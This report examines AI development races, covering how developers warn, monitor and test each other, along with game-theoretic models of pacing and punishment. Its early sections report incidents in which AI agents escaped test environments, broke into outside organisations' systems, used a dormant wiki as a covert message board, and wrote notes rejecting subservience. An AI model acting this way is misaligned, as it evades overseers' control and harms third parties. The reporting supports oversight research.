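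Warnings had also failed to get through inside OpenAI. In late May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant these observations were. OpenAI attributes this to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of trouble. That explanation doesn't involve fear of rivals, so the episode is not good evidence of a hysteresis trap.

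Anthropic's response is the best evidence that a warning can make a rival more careful. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and began checking 141,006 past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, which might have stayed undiscovered for much longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

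Anthropic also used the comparison to its advantage. It commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. Claude had internet access because of a misconfiguration, while OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It also pointed out that its most recent model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

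Anthropic had claimed in August that it didn't need to slow down, but on September 1 it disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the time of the disclosure, it had resumed most of that training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic slowed down after finding similar problems in its own records, which fits the early-warning model's point about verification. OpenAI's disclosure might have had less effect on a company that could not check for the same fault.

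### The incidents that followed

OpenAI was slower to disclose misconduct that no victim had reported. On September 4, outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The next day, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

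OpenAI then published a voluntary framework for reporting such behaviour, along with six cases. In one, a model in training left itself notes saying it had no obligation to be subservient (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Secrecy does not explain all of the delays, because OpenAI itself had learned of three of the four cases added that week only in August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

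The 19 cases may be a small selection. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. That total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's list. Rivals still can't use 19 chosen cases to work out how often OpenAI's models misbehave.

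A company has less room to choose what to show when it reports a failure rate from a defined set of tests. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its testing environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of an experiment in which it could not otherwise complete the task. The company still chooses which experiment to run and what counts as an attempt.

The incidents also helped bring about the September calls for pacing. There is no comparable public evidence that they made a rival speed up. But a company would have little reason to admit doing so, and the incidents did reveal that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model.

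### Confidential channels in practice

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These exchanges are confidential, so outsiders know little about how often members warn one another of a dangerous capability or what they do in response.

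Unlike Ding's confidential channel, the Forum is made up of competitors, so a warning shared there is hidden from the public but not from rivals. It may therefore spur them on just as a public warning would. But it also lets other developers test their own models for the same problem, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident.

Reporting software flaws privately to their maintainers is closer to Ding's channel, and Anthropic did this with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. But Google and Microsoft maintain much of the world's software and also develop AI, so Anthropic could hardly have helped them fix their software without revealing something about its model.

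Reporting a warning to a government can keep it from rivals more completely. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. Even when an incident does fit, the report may go no further than the regulator, and defenders can act only if someone passes the warning on. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed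 a coordinator that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and send them to the people able to respond.

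## Can developers see enough of each other to cooperate?

Each developer decides for itself when to publish a warning, so its rivals can't rely on warnings to find out whether it is keeping a promise to hold back. They need another way to see what it is doing, soon enough to respond. The detection lag is the time between when a developer changes its conduct and when its rivals find out.

### Repeated play

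Two developers that play the prisoner's dilemma once will both race. If they play it repeatedly, with no known last round, each can be careful until it learns that the other has raced, and then race forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. δ is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the race may end before the next round.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from before, B earns 3 in every round if both stay careful, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If B starts racing and A notices after *k* rounds, B earns 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every later round, which is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good for B if

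δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Rounds before A notices (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which B stays careful | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

B will cooperate only if what happens after A discovers the racing matters at least half as much to B as what happens now. Ordinary impatience seldom prevents this, because a company that discounts the future by 20 per cent a year still gives payoffs three months away about 95 per cent of their full weight. The chance that the race will end first matters more. If B sees a 60 per cent chance that it will have won before A finds out, later rounds count at most 0.4 times as much as the present, so B races. A larger payoff from racing alone also makes cooperation harder. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, later rounds would have to count at least 0.75 times as much as the present.

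False alarms can also end cooperation. Suppose A learns at once when B races, but in each round there is also a 10 per cent chance that A wrongly concludes that B has raced. The δ that B needs rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.56, but cooperation now ends after ten rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. Good monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because racing from the start is still an equilibrium if each developer expects the other to do it.

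### Deciding when to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning from what they have built.

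A firm compares the percentage by which another month of development would raise its future profits with the chance that the month brings disaster. If profits would rise by 3 per cent and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, the firm continues. If the chance of disaster is 4 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. For firms that are level with each other, the stopping threshold is the point where the two rates are equal.

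If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this threshold. A firm at the threshold whose rival has just stopped gains nothing by going on, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will as well, and both prefer stopping together to going on. They may stop earlier, but at least one goes as far as a firm with no serious competitor would. With one set of the paper's numbers, technology ends up between about 1.9 and 3.5 units, so competing firms can still develop it nearly twice as far as a firm with no serious competitor would.

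A detection lag weakens this argument. If one firm stops, its rival keeps advancing until it notices, taking some of the first firm's profits and prolonging the danger. If the average lag is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If the lag is shorter, stopping first is worthwhile, but each firm would rather stop second. Both therefore delay, and they pass the threshold by an amount roughly proportional to the lag.

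In the paper's main example, the critical average lag is 15 units of time. Firms can tolerate such a long lag only because the danger is extreme, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time that development continues. A smaller danger would require faster detection.

### When faster detection backfires

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The table applies the paper's formulas to firms with trust of about 8 per cent and gives the value of each of four strategies per unit of current profit.

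| Strategy | Average lag of 4 | Average lag of 1 | Average lag of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a date when a willing rival will also stop | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Go on until news arrives that the rival has stopped on that date | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first, while a willing rival waits for news | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Never stop | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 4, each firm does best to stop on the agreed date, because waiting for confirmation would prolong the danger too much. With a lag of 1, confirmation comes soon enough that each firm prefers to wait for it. But stopping first is still worse than never stopping, so both wait and neither stops. With a lag of 0.5, the first firm to stop can expect a willing rival to follow so soon that stopping first is slightly better than never stopping.

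These cases illustrate the paper's three zones of trust, whose boundaries depend on the lag. In the low zone, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. In the medium zone, an immediate joint stop and an endless race are both equilibria. In the high zone, a firm can gain by stopping first, which limits the chance that two willing firms race forever. At 8 per cent trust, the boundary between the low and medium zones is at a lag of about 2.3 units, and the firms enter the high zone only when the lag falls to about 0.56. Even then, two willing firms may race forever up to 90 per cent of the time with a lag of 0.5, and up to 30 per cent of the time with instant detection.

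This reversal requires deep distrust. In the example, it happens only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms that trust each other more never fall into the low zone as detection improves. The result is a reason for caution about partial transparency between firms that deeply distrust each other, but a weak argument for secrecy in general.

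### Hidden models

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms slow down and speed up again, which is closer to what developers mean by pacing. The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. In the model, there is no risk of disaster if both firms advance together at the threshold as it rises.

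Suppose a firm's profit grows at the rate *α* when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at the rate *β* when its rival does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is the only equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between those cutoffs, both are equilibria. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, as mentioned earlier. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.9 of the firms' top speed (*g* = 0.9), they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms would then give up little growth by pacing. A developer that shares its safety research may therefore make restraint easier for everyone.

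The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. The threat is weaker if firms use new models internally for a while before rivals see them. A firm that secretly races during a lag of *L* gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. The next table gives the longest lag at which the firms can still sustain pacing, for the same numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to multiply its profit about sevenfold while its rival stands still.

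| Hazard | Below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag at which pacing survives | None | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.61 | Any |

Learning quickly about each other's progress helps firms most when the danger is moderate. When the danger is small, they race even if they see everything, and when it is great enough, they can pace without seeing much. A shorter delay can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

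Both papers describe two firms that agree on how dangerous each level of technology is. In reality there are more than two developers, and they disagree about the danger. The argument for stopping under perfect observation extends to more firms, but the results on lags and trust cover only two. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops also can't restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if it could, the threat to resume might support an earlier stop or carry the race past the threshold.

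The least realistic assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is that a hidden model creates no profit and no danger until its developer deploys it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A hidden model can also speed up its developer's research, which makes secret racing more tempting than it is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

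### What rivals can observe

Even without an agreement, developers already learn a good deal about what their rivals can do, but little about whether those rivals are holding back.

| What rivals observe | What it reveals | How late | Trade secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Abilities, behaviour and price | Weeks or months after internal use begins | Few methods, but rivals can imitate the outputs |
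| Data centres and chips | How much a developer could train | Construction is visible long in advance, but the use of the chips is not | Few |
| Hiring | Priorities, and sometimes methods | Weeks or months | Possibly many, because people take know-how with them |
| Leaks | Almost anything, often incomplete or wrong | Days, or never | Whatever leaks |
| Mutual testing | How the shared models behave | Months, if the models are already public | Few for public models, many for unreleased ones |
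| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, training and safety practices | Days for the evaluator, weeks or months for rivals | Many to the evaluator, few to rivals after redaction |

Researchers can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images and building permits, but not how a company divides its chips between serving customers, running experiments and training the next model. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, for example, would not have been visible from outside its data centres.

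Employees often move between the leading companies, and California law generally voids agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Even if they take no documents, their new employer learns from them what worked at their old company. This knowledge is more useful for catching up than for checking whether their old company is keeping its promises, and it goes out of date after they leave.

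Leaks are faster but unreliable. The rumour that set off OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was wrong about which problem the two mathematicians had solved. Other leaks are more accurate, such as the leaked information that placed Claude Mythos Preview in a new tier of models, larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus line.

Released models are the easiest to study, but outsiders often can't use a company's best model. Mythos Preview was already finding serious vulnerabilities when Anthropic announced it, and OpenAI worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model still in training. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group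 of agents running without human knowledge. The study covered February and March 2026 and came out on May 19, so rivals who relied on it learned what METR had found at least seven weeks after the period it covered.

These cases show a gap between internal and public models but don't measure it. The gap may also grow even if the time lag stays the same. If a developer doubles its rate of progress, three months of secrecy hide as much progress as six months did before.

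### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published results on August 27. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as or better than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer when they were unsure, up to 70 per cent of the time in one set of tests.

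The exercise showed that competitors can examine each other's work and publish unflattering findings without a quarrel. Each company used much the same access as an ordinary customer, so the exercise gave away few secrets but also couldn't reveal whether either company was racing. The results also came late. By the time they appeared, Claude Opus 4 had been public for three months and o3 for four, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

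To check a rival's promise about its pace of development, a company would have to test the rival's unreleased models, which would reveal what the rival most wants to hide. Developers are already wary of copying and monitor outside use of their public models for signs of it. METR's Frontier Risk Report suggests that an outside group could do the testing instead, since four competitors gave one such group a kind of access that they would hardly have given one another.

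### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, the first step in the plan Amodei proposed in September, take this arrangement further. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. They could therefore notice a change in the pace of development long before a release. Anthropic also conceded that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

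On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival checking a promise to slow down would most want that compute and training information. The evaluator is meant to see it and share only its conclusions.

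On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI decides what each of them needs to see, and an employee would have wider access.

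OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. So if an employee mentioned an undisclosed training run, rivals might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

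Rivals must also trust the evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that have no other significant business with the company and that control what they publish. On September 18, the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture fits the letter's conditions poorly because the two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. METR fits them better because it took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although it did accept free use of Anthropic's models.

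Even a trusted evaluator can shorten the detection lag only as far as its publishing schedule allows. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate urgent findings. If a company breaks a promise the day after a quarterly report, the violation could stay hidden for three months. If safety knowledge advances at half the company's top speed, as in the example above, the company would gain a six-week lead in that time, as long as the delay that Amodei called "very substantial". Evaluators could shorten the lag further by telling the other companies immediately that someone had broken a limit, without giving the evidence.

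Most of the work announced so far wouldn't detect such a breach anyway. OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment and safeguards, which matter for safety but are little help in judging speed. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to being able to detect a breach.

### What METR could establish

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its conclusions a week after the work ended.

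METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

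METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The arrangement is supposed to protect trade secrets this way, but competitors then have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a rival with full access might not have been sure what it meant.

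An estimate this uncertain could reveal only a flagrant breach. If Anthropic had promised that its progress would not speed up at all, the main measurement would count against it, though Anthropic could point to the analyses that gave 1.1. If it had promised to stay below twice its old rate, METR could not have told whether it had kept that promise. Promises about specific actions are much easier to check. Evaluators could use company records to see when a pretraining run began, or whether Anthropic had waited 14 days before using a new model for research.

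The outside review corrected one public impression. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. A rival relying on the public version would not have learned how close the estimate was to 2 until November.

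METR also took a different view of how close Anthropic was to its own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Both reviews gave outsiders a second opinion they could not have formed from the public reports alone, but each came about three months after the report it examined.

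The November assessment also disclosed information about Anthropic's capabilities. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the main finding the same day. A competitor could take it as a reason to hurry, or as evidence that Anthropic's call for pacing was insincere. The second reading would be unfair, because METR compared the whole year after October 2025 with earlier years, and Amodei didn't make his call until September. Still, monitoring that reassures a rival about a company's slowdown will also alarm it if the company speeds up.

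### Espionage

A company that can't get reliable information openly may try to steal it, but spying has two faults as a way to support cooperation. It deters a rival from cheating only if the rival expects to be caught, and a spy the rival doesn't know about won't create that expectation. A company that discovers a breach by spying also can't show its evidence without admitting that it spied.

Spies tend to steal a developer's methods as well as learn about its progress. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Stolen methods help rivals catch up, and in the 2013 race model, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful.

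Spying can do further harm if it is discovered, because discovery can increase enmity. In the version of that model where everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader whose capability is 0.4 ahead runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5, and a 60 per cent risk if enmity rises to 1. The effect may be small if the victim already assumed that its rivals were spying. But companies usually respond to theft by tightening security, which also makes it harder for rivals to see whether those companies are keeping their promises.

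## Would rewards and punishments make rivals more careful?

A developer that learns a rival is cutting corners can respond by doing the same, which is the threat behind the repeated game. It could instead slow the rival down or help careful developers. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied these options since 2019, using a model where companies copy the most successful strategies. In 2026, two experiments placed people and language models in a very similar race.

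### The evolutionary race model

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two companies compete over many rounds. In each round, each company develops its AI either safely or unsafely.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Income from AI products in each round, which the companies share in proportion to their speed | 4 |
| *c* | Cost of safety work in each round, which only a safe company pays | 1 |
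| *s* | Speed of an unsafe company, if a safe one moves at speed 1 | 1.5 |
| *B* | Prize for finishing first, which the companies split if they tie | 10,000 |
| *W* | Length of the race: a safe company needs *W* rounds and an unsafe one *W*/*s* | 100 |
| *d* | Probability that a company that is always unsafe has a disaster and loses all its earnings | Varies |

A company that is unsafe half the time runs half the risk *d*. Leaving the prize and the disaster aside, a company earns the following in one round:

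| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1.0 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Company is unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2.0 |

Two safe companies split the income of 4 and each pay 1 for safety. If only one is safe, it gets 1.6 of the income and pays 1, while its faster rival gets 2.4. A single round is therefore a Deadlock, where both companies earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe.

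The prize and the risk of disaster can reverse that ranking over the whole race. Suppose *d* is 60 per cent. Two safe companies split the prize after 100 rounds, so each averages 51 per round, 50 from the prize and 1 from sales. An unsafe company racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, so it averages about 152 per round. It has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping this, so its expected average is 61, while its safe rival's is 0.6. Two unsafe companies expect 31 each, which makes the race as a whole a prisoner's dilemma.

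The model is evolutionary because companies copy each other instead of working out the best strategy. Each company in a population of 100 sometimes compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's conduct, which is more likely the more the other earns relative to it. At the strength of imitation that Han and colleagues use, a company copies one that earns 10 more about 73 per cent of the time. In a large population, the conduct that earns more when half the companies follow each is more likely to take over. With that even split, unsafe companies would average 46 and safe ones 26, so unsafe conduct spreads until everyone earns 31 instead of the 51 they would earn if all were safe.

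With a large prize and *s* at 1.5, unsafe conduct spreads when *d* is between about 33 and 78 per cent, even though the companies would earn more if all of them were safe. In general, these limits are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Above the upper limit, the danger is great enough for safety to spread by itself. Below the lower limit, companies are unsafe and earn more than if they were all safe. From about 67 to 78 per cent, the race is a stag hunt, but companies still drift away from safety because a safe company that meets an unsafe one earns almost nothing. The range is wider when more than two companies race, since one unsafe company can take the prize from all the others.

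Retaliation doesn't help in a short race like this one. Han and colleagues include companies that start by acting safely and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy can sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here one unsafe round puts the rival permanently ahead, and the prize is worth far more than anything the other company can regain by racing later.

If the race is so long that sales matter more than the prize, the result depends on how often outsiders expose unsafe conduct. Suppose they expose it in half of all rounds, an exposed company loses that round's income, and *d* is 20 per cent. Two unsafe companies would then each earn an average of about 1.2 per round, compared with 1.0 each for two safe companies. Safe conduct still spreads, because a safe company takes the whole market whenever its rival is exposed. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators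 should encourage risk-taking in such a case.

That conclusion leaves out harm to customers and the public. If that harm were counted, safety would be better for society at a lower *d*. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises race models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests and neglecting the social setting. In practice, shared safety tests or agreements to share profits might make competition less extreme.

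### Slowing an unsafe rival

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds companies that punish. A punisher is always safe, and it slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, but doing so also slows the punisher. It might punish a rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it.

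Punishment can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. Suppose each loses 1.5 in speed when a punisher meets an unsafe company. The unsafe company stops, the punisher goes backwards, and neither ever finishes. The punisher gets −1 per round and the unsafe company gets 0. When two punishers meet, they earn 51 each, and with *d* at 60 per cent, two unsafe companies earn 31 each. In an evenly split population, punishers average 25 and unsafe companies 15, so punishers take over.

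Punishment this severe removes the whole range in which unsafe conduct spreads against the common interest, while milder punishment removes part of it. With a very large prize, punishers beat unsafe companies when *d* is above 67 per cent if each side loses 0.75 in speed, and above 56 per cent if each loses 1.125. Punishment works here even though both sides lose the same amount of speed, whereas in most models of cooperation it works only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. It is more powerful in a race because an unsafe company that can't finish loses the prize, which is nearly everything it was racing for.

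Punishment reduces unsafe conduct most when it slows the punisher little and the rival a lot, but it can also leave companies worse off. If punishing slows a company by only 0.1 and its unsafe rival by 1, the punisher moves at 0.9 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. Punishers then take over even if *d* is 10 per cent, where unsafe companies would earn 69 each and safe ones only 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because it suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the companies as a group.

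The same example shows why a company might accuse a careful rival of being unsafe. If punishing slows the target a lot and sets the punisher back only a little, it can help the punisher win whether or not the target was unsafe. Han and colleagues mention that companies may slow competitors for bad reasons, for instance with cyberattacks, but in their model companies punish only rivals that really were unsafe. The punishers also learn of unsafe conduct after one round, whereas real developers can take much longer to detect it in each other.

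Punishment is also hard to sustain. Once the unsafe companies are gone, a safe company that never punishes does just as well as a punisher, so punishers can slowly disappear. Unsafe companies can then return, and the cycle starts again.

A high rate of safe conduct doesn't guarantee a good result overall. In the severe example, a punisher and an unsafe company together earn −1 per round, while a safe company that didn't punish and its unsafe rival would together expect 62. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) makes the more general point that, in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, rewards and punishments can raise cooperation while lowering the total payoff, once losses from the incentives are counted.

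### Speeding up a careful one

Companies in the incentives paper can also reward each other. A company that does this is always safe and gives up some speed to make other safe companies faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Safe companies that give nothing beat unsafe companies when *d* is above 78 per cent. Rewards lower this threshold only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If a giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, the threshold for givers is 44 per cent.

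Safe companies that reward other safe companies remain rare, because a safe company does best by accepting rewards and giving none. These givers still reduce unsafe conduct, because they can displace unsafe companies before being displaced themselves by safe companies that give nothing. If companies can both reward and punish, punishers displace givers in the same way, and the result is much the same as with punishment alone.

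Punishment usually reduces unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only if the giver gives up a lot and the recipient gains even more. But rewards, unlike punishment, don't suppress useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the danger is unknown, and punishment once it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

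The argument for rewards is weaker if speed itself is dangerous. In this model, a safe company runs no risk however fast it goes, so speeding it up does no harm. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, speeding up the leading company could push its capability further ahead of safety knowledge. Sharing safety research would be less of a problem than sharing computing power or engineers.

### Threats that onlookers can see

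A punishment may also deter companies that only hear about it. Cimpeanu and Han (2020) study this in *Making an Example*, using a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with 100 players. A punisher gives up some of its payoff to penalize a player who defects against it, then a little more to advertise the punishment. Fearful defectors cooperate with any punisher whose warning they have seen, but still defect against everyone else.

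Without advertising, punishment raises cooperation only when the penalty is more than about three times the punisher's own loss. When advertising reduces payoffs only slightly, almost half the players cooperate even if the penalty is smaller than the punisher's loss, and about 70 per cent cooperate once it is more than one and a half times that loss. One punishment can make many fearful players cooperate, so punishers need to act less often and less wealth is lost. When penalties are large compared with the punisher's loss, the average payoff is around 75 with advertising and around −25 without it.

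These gains depend on some defectors heeding threats. If all defectors ignore them, advertising is only an extra expense. In one of Cimpeanu and Han's examples, punishers do better than these defectors once punishers make up half the population, but punishers who advertise must make up 60 per cent. Expensive advertising can also lower the average payoff even as it raises cooperation.

AI companies wouldn't need to spend much on advertising, since the press already reports their disputes. But a fearful company might hide its unsafe conduct, which Cimpeanu and Han's defectors can't do.

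Punishing a few prominent companies might influence the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models races on networks where each company competes only with those it is linked to. Unsafe conduct is much rarer if a few companies have far more links than the others, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on those few. If every company has four neighbours on a grid, the results barely differ from a race in which all companies compete with one another. The leading AI developers are closer to this last case, where the network makes little difference, because nearly all of them compete with one another.

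### How people played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. Each person played a company competing against one anonymous opponent and was paid £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. The payoffs in each round were 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0 units, as in the example above. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, and the player in front when it ended won 100 units, worth £2.

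Only a player who won or tied could have a disaster, which wiped out everything that player had earned from the race. For a player who had always been unsafe, the chance of a disaster was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Expected payoff if both are always safe | Expected payoff if both are always unsafe | Share of moves that were unsafe, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
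| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

People played unsafely somewhat less often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent than when it was 10 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent made no further difference, even though two unsafe players then stood to lose nearly everything. The researchers had registered the comparison between 60 and 90 per cent in advance, and the groups were big enough that they would probably have detected a large effect. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

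The opponent's last move better predicted whether a player would be unsafe. The odds of a player being unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. At that ratio, a player who was unsafe half the time after safe moves would be unsafe about 70 per cent of the time after unsafe ones. Players who were unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later.

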